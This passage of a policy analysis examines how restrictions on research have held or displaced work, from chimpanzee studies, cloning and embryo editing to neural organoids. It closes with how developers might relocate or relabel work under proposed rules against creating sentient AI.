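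Birch thinks the organoids he reviewed in 2024 are unlikely to be sentient, because most consist of tissue like that of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, with no working brainstem and no active blood flow. Their small size does not reassure him, because some organoids already have about as many neurons as a bee, around a million, and he regards bees as sentience candidates.

He describes a 2019 study as a wake-up call. Trujillo and colleagues grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded increasingly strong bursts of synchronised electrical activity. They used a statistical model, trained only on recordings from premature babies, to estimate the organoids' ages. For organoids older than 25 weeks, its estimates were better than chance. This shows some similarity in how electrical activity develops in organoids and premature babies, but not that the organoids were equivalent to babies'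 brains.

Other groups have grown organoids with simple inputs and outputs. One organoid developed the beginnings of eyes, and another grew connections into a mouse's spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. In 2025 a Stanford group joined four organoids into a chain that imitates the human pathway carrying pain signals from the skin to the cortex. The chain transmitted signals, but that is not evidence that it felt anything.

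### The brainstem rule

Scientists disagree about which parts of the brain produce feeling. Birch describes a range of views he considers reasonable. At one end, sentience requires structures found only in primates. At the other, the midbrain is enough, and so are different structures that do the same job in insects. People across this range agree that a human whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is not sentient. Some think the top of the brainstem helps to create experience, while others compare the brainstem to a power cable that switches on the cortex.

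Birch builds his "brainstem rule" on that agreement. A neural organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops, or grows connections into, a functioning brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The brainstem must include the midbrain. An artificial device that did the same job would also count. Meeting the rule means that people should start discussing precautions, though it does not prove sentience.

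For organoids that meet it, he suggests that a government could ban or pause the creation of that particular type. Alternatively, the government could require a licence, as British law does for animal experiments, and make scientists explain why they could not answer their question with a simpler organoid. He opposes a ban on all organoid research because it would protect tissue that might feel something but harm animals that clearly do.

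One objection is that the rule calls for precautions too early. The philosophers James Croxford and Tim Bayne argued in 2024 that consciousness depends on having a body and on representing the world, so an organoid that lacks both is not a plausible candidate for it. Birch accepts that scepticism about isolated tissue is a sensible starting point, but he thinks nobody can be confident that sentience would disappear if the body were gone and the brainstem still worked. He also warns that an organoid might feel pain without a body, as people with phantom pain feel it in a lost limb.

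A second objection is that the rule could apply too late. If the brainstem merely switches on the cortex, some other form of stimulation might do the same in an organoid without a brainstem. Birch allows for this by making the rule a sufficient but not a necessary condition, so other organoids could also qualify. A regulator might still use the rule as the legal threshold because it is easier to apply than an open question. Laboratories could then build large, active organoids that stop just short of having a brainstem, as some zebrafish researchers now end their experiments at five days.

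The rule may also be hard to apply. An organoid shows no outward signs of sleep, such as closed eyes, so scientists would have to recognise sleep and waking from electrical activity alone. The organoids in the 2019 study alternated between long quiet periods and short bursts of activity, so a regulator would need an agreed way to tell such a pattern from a sleep cycle.

### Who oversees neural organoids now

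Britain and the United States have no known rules in force that specifically address sentience in neural organoids. British animal law covers living vertebrates and cephalopods, so it applies to an organoid experiment only if scientists use a protected animal, for example by transplanting the tissue into a mouse. Consent rules protect the people who donate the original cells.

The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines exempt laboratory work on organoids from specialist review. The society found no biological evidence that neural organoids were conscious or could perceive pain, but told researchers to watch for signs of either as the tissues became more complex. The 2025 revision dealt with embryo models and left the exemption in place. The US National Academies also concluded in 2021 that existing oversight was adequate for the time being.

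This position is reasonable for simple cortical tissue, but it relies on researchers to notice when an organoid has become complex enough to need review. There is little sign that anyone chose neural organoids to escape animal law, and researchers have another reason to use them because they offer human tissue that a mouse cannot provide.

### How long the rules took to catch up

| What the rule left out | When the gap began or became practical | Later change | Time taken |
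|---|---|---|---|
| Cephalopods in EU law | 1986, with the first directive | Included in 2010 | 24 years |
| Birds not bred for research, in US law | 2002, when the Act covered them but no specific standards existed | Standards issued in 2023 | 21 years |
| Laboratory-bred rats and mice in US law | Early 1970s | None | More than 50 years so far |
| Cloned human embryos in British law | 1997, when scientists announced Dolly | Final court ruling in 2003 | 6 years |
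| Human blastocyst models in British practice | 2021 | Voluntary code in 2024 | 3 years |
| Neural organoids | 2013, with the first human brain organoids | No rule on sentience | 13 years so far |

These intervals run from the appearance of a gap to a change in the rules, because nobody in these cases first measured how much work had moved. Often something other than displaced work prompted the change. Evidence about pain brought cephalopods under EU law, and a lawsuit almost brought rats and mice under the US Animal Welfare Act. Scientists working on embryo models wanted guidance partly to keep public trust and avoid harsher legislation.

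Voluntary guidance arrived soonest, probably because a small professional group can agree on it without a parliament. But it has less force than law, so its early arrival does not mean that the gap has closed. The exclusion of rodents in the United States shows how long a gap can last when many animals are excluded and the people who use them are well organised.

Australia's law already covered the blastocyst models of 2021 because parliament had adopted a definition in 2006 based on what an entity could develop into, not on how scientists had made it. The new American policy on pathogens similarly describes dangerous outcomes instead of listing organisms. The disadvantage of this approach is that officials have to judge an entity's potential before anyone has tested it, and nobody could ethically test whether a human embryo model can become a baby.

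## Which restrictions held, and what set them apart?

After the United States ended invasive research on chimpanzees, little of the work reappeared elsewhere. The same is true of bans on human reproductive cloning and of a voluntary pause on some genetic engineering in 1974 and 1975. The barriers to making babies from gene-edited embryos have also held since 2018, though private companies are now looking for ways around them. In most of these cases, demand was already weak or the technique was not ready, so the rule only partly explains the outcome.

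Restrictions that held attract less attention than those that pushed work elsewhere. Newspapers report it when a doctor completes a treatment in Mexico, but usually nobody records it when a scientist drops an idea because no funder would accept it. A collection of famous precedents will therefore make displacement look more common than it is. People who break a ban have good reason to hide it, however, so a restriction can also appear to have held when nobody has found the violations.

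### Invasive research on chimpanzees

Chimpanzee research was already rare when the US government restricted it. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) reports that only 53 of more than 94,000 active NIH projects used chimpanzees. Five facilities held all 937 chimpanzees available for research. NIH had stopped breeding its own in 1995, so the federally funded population would have largely died out by 2037 even without new restrictions.

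The committee behind the report concluded that most current biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It advised NIH to allow a biomedical study only if no other model would do, scientists could not ethically do the work on people, and giving it up would significantly slow or prevent important progress against a serious disease. NIH accepted these criteria. In 2013 it retired 310 chimpanzees and kept 50 in reserve (Mohney, 2015, *NIH Says It's Retiring All Research Chimpanzees*). It later gave up the reserve colony as well, having approved no new biomedical projects since the 2013 decision (NIH, 2015). From May 2016 it would give new grants only for noninvasive work such as observing behaviour (Dev, *NIH Issues Notice on Research Involving Chimpanzees*).

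These funding conditions did not bind companies. But in June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service classified captive chimpanzees as endangered. Anyone who wanted to do research that might harm these animals then needed a permit, whoever funded the work. Five months later, NIH knew of nobody who had applied.

Moving abroad was also difficult. No laboratory in the European Union had experimented on chimpanzees since 1999, and several countries had banned or tightly restricted the use of great apes. Foreign companies and academics had instead been bringing their work to the United States, where they paid for 27 studies between 2005 and 2010, mostly on hepatitis C. The American restrictions therefore closed off the country that foreign researchers had been using. The committee could not establish whether China or India kept chimpanzees for research, so some work may have continued unseen.

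Whether the rule or falling demand ended the research depends on the field. Scientists studying HIV had already switched to macaque monkeys, and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline had voluntarily stopped using great apes in research. But the number of NIH projects involving chimpanzees was not falling before 2011. It ranged from 38 in 2002 to 52 in 2007, although some of those projects used only genetic sequences or other material from the animals. NIH cited "significantly reduced demand" in 2015, but its own limits had caused some of that reduction.

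Hepatitis researchers lost the most. The committee split evenly over whether they still needed chimpanzees to develop a hepatitis C vaccine. In *The Chimpanzee Model of Viral Hepatitis* (2017), Lanford, Walker and Lemon argue that the loss of the animals "stymied" work on that vaccine and on a cure for hepatitis B, which chronically infects more than 250 million people. They say other primates can help to test vaccine strategies but cannot show whether a hepatitis C vaccine works. Lanford had an interest in this because he had funding from a primate research centre that kept chimpanzees. He and his coauthors also report that two of the last hepatitis B treatments tested on chimpanzees went on to human trials, so research on a cure did not stop altogether. The first hepatitis C cure that did not rely on interferon, an older drug with severe side effects, won approval in 2014, which removed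 one of the main reasons for using chimpanzees.

At least one group changed methods because of the limits. Mount Sinai, a medical school in New York, reports that its researchers turned to macaques after NIH restricted chimpanzee research. They grew liver cells from macaque stem cells and showed that hepatitis C could multiply in them. Cells in a dish do not suffer, but the researchers hoped the result would lead to a new animal model, which would mean infecting live monkeys. Macaques, which have less protection than chimpanzees, might then replace them in the laboratory.

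National counts cannot show how often this happened. American laboratories used 71,317 primates in 2010, up from 57,518 in 2000, according to Faunalytics' *Primates In Experiments By The Numbers*. The total rose 22 percent between 2015 and 2017, to about 76,000, according to IFLScience's *Scientific Testing On Primates Is At An All-Time High*. The 2015 figure was therefore about 62,000, so primate use fell while NIH was closing down chimpanzee research and rose afterwards. Several hundred chimpanzees are too few to explain either change. People interpret such changes in different ways, according to Speaking of Research's *Understanding US Annual Reports on Number of Animals in Research* (2019).

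### Human reproductive cloning

Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby in the almost thirty years since scientists announced Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning, which many members opposed because it also condemned cloning for research.

A few people said they would try anyway. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by members of a religious movement that regards cloning as a route to eternal life, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never allowed an independent test.

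Comparing the United States with Britain roughly separates the effect of a ban from other causes. Congress never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning because its members could not agree on whether to ban cloning for research too. Some states have bans, and the FDA says any attempt would need its permission, but the law was still weaker than in Britain, where Parliament made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001. No cloned child appeared in either country, so criminal law cannot be the main explanation.

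Danger better explains why restrictions on cloning humans held. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported two healthy cloned monkeys, from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. A doctor who tried the same with women would expect many miscarriages and perhaps badly injured children. Most infertile couples could also turn to ordinary fertility treatment or donated eggs and sperm, so few people had a strong reason to want a clone.

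Companies sell cloned dogs, cats and horses to owners who can afford them and accept the failures, but people have not extended the technique to human births. A similar market might have developed for human cloning if it had faced neither danger nor disapproval.

### Babies from edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but he had done the work secretly in China. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, and in 2021 China made the practice a crime. Apart from a third child from He's experiment, no further births are publicly known.

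Some people considered following him and stopped. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to use edited embryos to help deaf couples have hearing children. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead. In Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who studied embryo editing at Oregon Health & Science University, said that in six years he had seen no indication that anyone wanted to use it clinically. Several companies with that aim appeared in 2025.

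Undark names three companies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes Origin's laboratory, where scientists extract stem cells from donated embryos and use the cells to test gene editors. Such research is legal in the United States if it is privately funded. Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to let the FDA consider experiments that lead to a birth.

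The reporter Katherine Long told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Business Standard (2025) puts the company's funding at about $30 million and reports that it has promised not to begin human trials until it has established safety. According to a press investigation reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society as *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, executives privately said they had identified an interested couple with a genetic disease. If Preventive began its research in the Emirates because of American law, that would be relocation, but so far the reports show only plans. Alta Charo, a law professor who has long advised on bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" will come next.

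Demand for embryo editing has been limited because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose an unaffected one. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease-causing mutation, about half the embryos should be free of it. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* describes a Californian couple with eight chromosomally normal embryos, three of them without the father's mutation. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told the same outlet's source that editing would help only a tiny fraction of patients. Screening cannot help the rare couple whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and it disappoints others who produce few healthy embryos. Critics suspect that some companies want to sell improvements to healthy embryos, which would be a much larger market. Cathy Tie denies any interest in this.

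Comparison with mitochondrial replacement suggests that the law was not the only thing holding back embryo editing. The same congressional ban covers both techniques, yet John Zhang went to Mexico to complete his mitochondrial replacement treatment, while no American company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo anywhere. Zhang considered his technique ready. Editing was less reliable, and most of its possible patients could use embryo screening instead. As editing improves, the ban may become harder to maintain.

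An early violation could also go unnoticed. He Jiankui's work became public because he wanted it to, after the twins had been born. A private clinic might keep such work secret, and an edited child would not necessarily look different from other children.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins or genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments.

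No serious breach of the pause is known, although it had no legal force. The technique was only about a year old, so few researchers could use it, and most of them knew one another. There was almost no industry to take over the work. Researchers also had good reason to expect a short pause, so they had less to lose by waiting than by moving. Some still disliked it, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, was among those who argued at Asilomar for ending the restrictions.

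The safety rules that followed lasted longer and did cause some work to move. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took an attempt to clone the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site with the high-containment laboratory the experiment required. Genentech and its academic partners built their insulin genes chemically, which avoided the strictest precautions for natural human DNA, though they also had scientific reasons to prefer this method. Neither shift seems to have increased the danger, since Gilbert's group worked behind stronger barriers than it had at home and Genentech's method needed no unknown human DNA.

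By the end of the 1970s, most biologists had concluded from experience that the original fears were exaggerated, and NIH relaxed its rules. If the restrictions had remained strict as the biotechnology industry grew, more companies would probably have tried to get around them. The pause is therefore weak evidence about whether a long voluntary restriction would hold.

### Drug trials in prisons

Until the 1970s, American drug companies relied heavily on prisoners for the first tests of new drugs in people. According to an often-quoted FDA estimate from 1972, more than 90 percent of new drugs were first tested this way. Two companies had built their own research units inside Jackson State Prison in Michigan.

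Public anger over medical abuses led a national commission to recommend strict conditions for research on prisoners in 1976. Two years later the federal health department limited the prison research that it conducted or funded. That left out most commercial drug trials, so the FDA wrote a rule to cover them in 1980. Prisoners at Jackson, who got money and better conditions from the trials, sued to keep their right to take part, and the FDA suspended its rule before it took effect. By then most companies had left the prisons. Several states and the federal prison system had banned such trials, and companies feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

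As the number of prisoners in drug trials fell, companies recruited students, the unemployed and anyone else willing to spend days in a clinic for pay, because they still had to give a new drug to a small group of volunteers before the FDA would consider approving it. Nobody has calculated a displacement rate, but it was probably high, because the demand for these tests did not fall.

The restriction on drug trials in prisons was meant to protect people who could not freely refuse. Drug testing on people continued outside prison, but most of that shift was benign by this standard, since paid volunteers, unlike prisoners, can walk out. Poverty can still make refusal difficult. In 2005 the magazine *Bloomberg Markets* reported that a company in Miami was testing drugs on poor immigrants in a converted motel.

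### Mirror organisms

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, but thought that making one was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards making mirror bacteria themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

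The call not to make mirror bacteria allows research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. It also came before any company had a product to defend or any laboratory could make the organism. Both facts should make the restriction easier to accept, and the United States has since added a funding ban. But nobody can yet say whether the restriction works, because scientists have not had the ability to make a mirror bacterium and chosen not to.

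### All the cases side by side

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the history of each case, except for the few entries based on counts. "Substitutes" covers both other ways to reach the researchers' goal and other ways to continue the same work.

| Restriction | Instrument | Substitutes | Capable sites | Commercial demand | Detectability | Agreement among scientists | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
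| US stem cell limits, 2001 | Funding condition | Other funders; later, induced cells | Many | Low at first | High | Low | Mostly the funding; a little work went abroad |
| EU cosmetics bans | Testing and marketing bans | Good for some tests | Many | High | High in the EU, low abroad | Mixed | At most 88 traced tests, to chemicals law; foreign tests unknown |
| US pathogen pause, 2014 | Research pause through funding | Few | Few | Low | Moderate | Low | No known move abroad |
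| US limits on human-monkey embryos | Funding condition | Partial | Few | Low | Low until publication | Mixed | The experiments, to China |
| US bar on mitochondrial replacement | Approval requirement | Donor eggs | Few | Moderate | Low until announced | Mixed | One known treatment, to Mexico |
| EU rules on laboratory fish | Licensing | Younger larvae | Many | Moderate | Moderate | Unknown | Some experiments, to an unregulated age |
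| 14-day embryo limit | Ban on conduct | Embryo models | Few | Low | Moderate | High until recently | Possibly some work, to models |
| Chimpanzee research | Funding condition, then permits | Good, except for hepatitis | Five in the US | Low and falling | High | High, except on hepatitis | Some hepatitis work, to monkey cells |
| Reproductive cloning | Bans on conduct | Fertility treatment | Few | Low | Low before a birth | High | No confirmed births |
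| Births from edited embryos | Bans and a US approval bar | Embryo screening | Growing | Low but rising | Low | High, but weakening | No known births after He's; companies exploring other countries |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Voluntary research pause | Few | Few | Very low | Moderate | Fairly high | Nothing known during the pause |
| Prison drug trials | Funding rules, state bans, publicity | Paid volunteers | Many | High | High | Mixed | Most early trials, to paid volunteers |
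| Mirror organisms | Voluntary abstention, US funding ban | Mirror molecules for some uses | None yet | Low | Unknown | High | Nothing yet to move |

### What goes with displacement

Work was most likely to continue when an authority required the results. Drug companies could not win approval without early human trials, and chemical companies could not register some ingredients without safety data. Restricting one way of getting the data left the requirement in place. No authority required anyone to clone a baby or run hepatitis experiments on chimpanzees, so those projects could end.

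A substitute can help a restriction hold if it meets the need behind the forbidden work. Embryo screening gives most couples what they wanted from editing, which reduces the pressure on the ban, whereas another funder or a foreign clinic lets the forbidden work itself continue. A good substitute can also increase displacement while helping a restriction hold, as macaque cells did on a small scale when chimpanzee research was restricted.

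Having few capable sites helps a restriction hold only if all of them are under some restraint. Five American facilities held the country's research chimpanzees, and one government had authority over them all. Few laboratories could make human-monkey embryos either, but one in Kunming was willing to, so the work went ahead.

Agreement among scientists was high for most of the restrictions that held and low for the stem cell limits. The 2014 pathogen pause is an exception, since scientists disagreed bitterly about it, yet no work is known to have moved abroad. Weak demand may also partly explain the agreement. It is easier to oppose cloning babies when the attempt would injure them and few patients are asking for it. The dispute over embryo editing has grown as the technique has improved.

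The type of instrument alone does not clearly predict whether a restriction held. Stem cell researchers responded to funding conditions by turning to other funders, but similar conditions on chimpanzee research held, with help from the endangered species rule. It is even harder to tell whether detectability mattered, because a restriction that was secretly violated would appear in the table as a success.

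Thirteen cases are too few to show which of these factors matter. Even if each of the six factors in the table had only two values, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the cases could cover at most thirteen. The factors also tend to occur together. Cloning, for instance, had low demand, a good substitute and wide disapproval, and its history doesn't show which of these the restriction needed in order to hold. Changing a few of the ratings would also change the pattern.

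Including the restrictions on chimpanzee research and cloning reduces the bias towards cases where work moved elsewhere, but does not remove it, because these restrictions are famous too. For a fairer sample, researchers could list every project that a large funder or regulator refused on ethical grounds over ten years, then find out what each applicant did next. This would count scientists who quietly gave up the work as well as those who moved it elsewhere.

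## Where could work go if rules on sentient AI were adopted?

A ban on deliberate attempts to create sentient AI would directly restrict only a few research groups. To restrict the large AI companies, a rule would have to cover work that merely risks creating sentience, and most of that work has other aims. Developers could probably avoid either kind of rule most easily by describing their systems as not sentient, because there is no reliable test for sentience. Some brain emulation researchers might also turn to de novo AI, but they are so few that they would probably add little to a field that already receives nearly all the funding.

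### What the proposals would forbid

Thomas Metzinger has narrowed his call for a moratorium over the years. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2018), he asked the European Union to ban all research on its territory that "risks or directly aims at" artificial consciousness. In 2021 he proposed a worldwide ban until 2050, but it would cover risky research only if the researchers knew of the risk. In a Sentience Institute podcast, *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he denied that the moratorium would stop machine learning. He would withhold resources from people who say they want to build conscious machines and from people who know they might do so and don't care, which is closer to a funding condition than to a ban.

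Birch thinks the moratorium deserves debate but may go further than necessary. He suggests a licence for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of creating them. To get a licence, a company would have to follow a code of good practice. The code might require it to justify its work to an independent panel, disclose how many possibly sentient systems it makes, and immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal.

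The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing advanced AI regularly for consciousness and giving systems that might be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Her proposal would regulate how people treat such systems more than whether they create them. Birch points out that no adequate test exists for language models, and that equal protection means little where the law does not protect laboratory rats.

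Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, wants to stop the development of more advanced AI. In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, she argues that we can infer a good deal about an animal's feelings because its brain shares an evolutionary origin with ours. Language models have no such origin, so we may learn nothing from their words about what they feel, if they feel anything. Others on the Effective Altruism Forum, where her post appeared, want governments to prevent artificial sentience altogether for now, or at least to forbid systems that suffer.

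Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood, but it would not stop anyone from creating a system that could suffer.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would have to change course | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's EU ban | Research in the EU that aims at artificial consciousness or risks it | Possibly most AI developers in the EU | Work in another country |
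| Metzinger's global moratorium | Research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it | A few consciousness researchers, and companies that admit a risk | Deny the aim or the knowledge |
| Birch's licensing | Unlicensed work with even a small risk | Possibly the whole AI industry | Dispute that there is a risk |
| Schneider's testing and protection | Treatment of possibly conscious AI | Developers of advanced AI | Rely on the lack of a test |
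| Elmore's pause | More advanced AI models | The leading AI companies | Run more copies of existing models |

### Why intent matters

A rule against trying to create sentient AI would apply to very few people. Metzinger told the Sentience Institute that he knew of at least four groups that had more or less said they would create artificial consciousness if they could, because everybody wants to go down in history. A regulator could probably find such scientists, since they have to announce a discovery to get credit for it.

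A ban on research that aims to create consciousness would be easy to avoid by stating a different aim. Suppose a laboratory builds a "global workspace", a design based on the theory that a mind is conscious of whatever information it makes available to all its parts at once. The laboratory could describe the project as an attempt to create consciousness or as a way to improve a robot's planning. The software would be the same, but the ban would apply only under the first description.

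Companies may also cause suffering unintentionally by pursuing a feature that produces it. Metzinger suggests that artificial suffering could become commercially attractive if it made AI learn faster, for example by giving a system a motive that applied to many kinds of task and that it could not switch off. A developer could seek such a persistent motive without asking whether it caused suffering.

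The other half of Metzinger's moratorium depends on what researchers know. Birch objects that people can know of a risk only if they believe in it, and he suspects that most AI researchers do not believe they are risking sentience. They can still be reckless without that belief, just as a drunk driver who feels safe is reckless. Metzinger accepts this gap, saying in the interview that nobody could ever forbid well-meaning people from creating consciousness by surprise, and that limits on research need very good reasons.

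A rule on knowingly taking risks could still apply to the leading AI companies, but it might affect the most careful ones first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research programme on AI welfare in 2025 and acknowledged that its models might conceivably be conscious. A regulator could treat that as evidence of a known risk, while a competitor that had never investigated could say it knew of none. Companies would then have a reason to stop investigating, which would deprive regulators of the research they most need.

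A legislature could instead hold developers to what a reasonable developer ought to have known, as the law does with drivers. The problem, according to Birch, is that nobody understands sentience well enough to say which kinds of AI carry an unacceptable risk, whereas governments understand what makes driving dangerous. Officials applying the American pathogen policy also have to predict outcomes, but they know how to recognise an outbreak.

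Birch considers a moratorium limited to research with a clear path to a sentience candidate. It would cover neuron-by-neuron emulation of the nervous system of an animal that is itself a sentience candidate, the artificial evolution of virtual nervous systems, and even a minimal global workspace. It would leave out language models, which have caused most of the public debate, but include some very simple programs that their designers assume could not feel anything. If it also included language models, it would cover virtually the whole AI industry.

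A rule drawn this way would restrict brain emulation but not most trained AI. It has a scientific rationale, since animal nervous systems are known to produce feeling. It may also be easier to enact, since emulating animal nervous systems has little commercial value, according to Birch, and language models have immense value. A legislature that wanted to act on sentience without confronting the AI industry might therefore choose this rule for reasons unrelated to the risk.

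Birch's licensing scheme does not solve the problem of scope, but he argues that a wide scope does less damage when companies must follow a code than when they must stop the work. They would also have less reason to leave the country, although he expects them to resist the transparency he wants.

### Another country or a private laboratory

Metzinger predicted in 2018 that AI research would very likely move to countries with low safety standards and little political transparency, and compared this to tax evasion. He thought international cooperation could prevent it in principle, but that existing incentives made this highly unlikely.

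The history of other restrictions gives his prediction mixed support, since the American pathogen pause led to no known move of research abroad. But AI research is easier to move than a high-security laboratory. A company can rent computers in another country while its staff stay where they are, so a national ban would have to cover what residents do on foreign computers.

The early stages of brain emulation are harder to move because a group has to preserve brain tissue, image it with expensive microscopes and trace the connections between neurons. But the finished map is a computer file that the group can send anywhere, so a country that allowed mapping but banned running an emulation would do little to stop a determined group with partners abroad. Banning the mapping would be more effective, but it would also stop neuroscientists who have no interest in emulation.

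A regional ban would miss some of the work it was meant to stop, even if no researchers moved. Metzinger's 2018 proposal gives three examples of work that combines neuroscience and AI to promote machine consciousness. One was a paper by Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider, two of whom worked in Paris. The other two were by Michael Graziano, at Princeton, and Ryota Kanai, who founded a company in Tokyo.

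Metzinger still sees value in a moratorium that covers only one or two regions. He told the Sentience Institute that other countries would copy a region's high ethical standards if they saw that it could keep them and still make money. He added that many governments were already watching Europe's rules on AI. If he is right, a restriction in one place could reduce risky work elsewhere, just as the policing in Jersey City reduced crime in nearby streets. But a region that gives up research with little commercial value may not set much of an example for other governments.

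Private laboratories are a more immediate problem than foreign ones. Metzinger observed in 2018 that most cutting-edge AI research had already left publicly funded institutions for private companies. A condition on public funding would have little effect on these companies, because they do not need the money.

He is also pessimistic about the companies' influence on governments. From 2018 to 2020 he served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. By his account, the group deleted artificial suffering and other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing them would harm their marketing. This is one disappointed member's account, but he also says that many members without a commercial motive dismissed the subject as science fiction.

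Some work could become secret. Metzinger assumes that well-hidden research is already under way, perhaps in the military, though he offers no evidence. Birch takes animal research rules as a model. In Britain and many other countries, it is illegal to experiment on sentient animals in complete secrecy. Reviewers see the plans but must keep them confidential. A similar system could protect a company's trade secrets, but it would not detect a laboratory that never applied for a licence.

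Metzinger hopes that scientists might restrain themselves, and he praises the influenza researchers who paused their own work in 2012. But the four groups he mentions would have to give up something they have said they want. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) also rejects his argument for restraint as unsound, saying it rests on a category error. It says he predicts "human-like suffering", although he allows that machines might suffer in ways humans cannot imagine.

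Public opinion may be more favourable to such rules. The Sentience Institute's interviewer said that 58 percent of Americans surveyed in 2021 supported a ban on developing sentience in AI, but that the survey did not show how many cared enough to vote on it.

### Calling the system something else

Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, it must have a conscious model of itself, that model must include bad states, and the system must be unable to recognise the model as a model, so that it cannot distance itself from those states. He would accept an early end to the moratorium if research justified it, and said in the interview that knowing a necessary condition would let people identify systems that are safe to build.

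Developers could then design systems to stay outside the rule. If the theory is right, this is a benign form of method substitution, and Metzinger recommends studying it. He describes a possible system that would identify with awareness itself rather than with a self that can be hurt.

A company could also claim an exemption by saying that its system had no self-model. Checking this would be difficult because, as Birch explains, a large AI system can learn algorithms in training that its designers never intended, and when he wrote, researchers could not inspect models well enough to find them. An emulation of an animal's brain would be easier to assess. Birch would take its behaviour at face value, since it has not learned from human writing how a sentient being talks.

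A law like Ohio's bill, which would declare all AI nonsentient, could make relabelling even easier. A company could argue that a rule on creating sentient AI didn't cover any system in that state.

The moratorium might also encourage research that leads to the result it forbids. Metzinger wants more funding for a theory of suffering that would apply to machines as well as animals. He admits somebody will want to test such a theory by building a robot that suffers, and that the theory could help people cause suffering on purpose. He suggests scientists might do some of this research in private, with safety measures, until they know how to prevent the suffering. That could keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the researchers had gone beyond studying machine suffering and created it.

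### Pauses and intrusive enforcement

Elmore's pause would avoid arguments about intent, because it would apply to more advanced AI systems regardless of what their makers intended. But a reader of her post pointed out that stopping more advanced systems would not stop people from creating artificial minds. If companies couldn't build a larger model, they might run many more copies of smaller ones to do the same work. If the smaller models suffered even slightly, the pause could increase total suffering.

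The reader compared this to replacing beef with chicken, where people eat fewer large animals but many more small ones. Elmore accepted that it could happen in principle, but she thought the benefits of more time would be much greater, and that a campaign needs a message people can easily understand. Her answer is reasonable as a political judgement, but it doesn't address how many copies companies would run. A pause could limit total computing power, but that would be much harder to negotiate.

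Another commenter expected that within ten years anyone with a personal computer would be able to create a digital being with human-level abilities. Enforcing a ban would then "mean controlling every single computer everywhere", which seemed to the commenter to imply a totalitarian world government. Elmore replied that we can "ban stuff today and deal with the situation as it is" instead of treating predictions as inevitable.

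For the most advanced AI, Elmore's argument is stronger at present. Training such a model takes a large data centre and huge numbers of specialised chips, so a government could inspect a few companies without searching anyone's home. The objection will become stronger if the necessary computing power becomes cheap.

Small brain simulations already raise the problem the commenter describes. In 2024 scientists in California published a fruit fly brain simulation, built from a public map of the fly's neurons, that can run on a laptop. The simulation treats neurons as simple, nearly identical units and has no body, so it falls well short of an emulation. But Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, so a strict rule on emulating their nervous systems might apply to improved versions of a program that anyone can download.

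### How far brain emulation has come

Researchers have made more progress in mapping brains than in emulating them. In 1986 scientists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In October 2024 an international group published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in April 2025, contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons.

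A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how they affect one another. Chemical signals change how neurons respond, and connections strengthen or weaken as an animal learns. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011 to build a digital worm, has not reproduced the animal's full behaviour, even though its wiring has been public for decades.

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from data on many animals, so a rule on copying a particular brain would not cover it.

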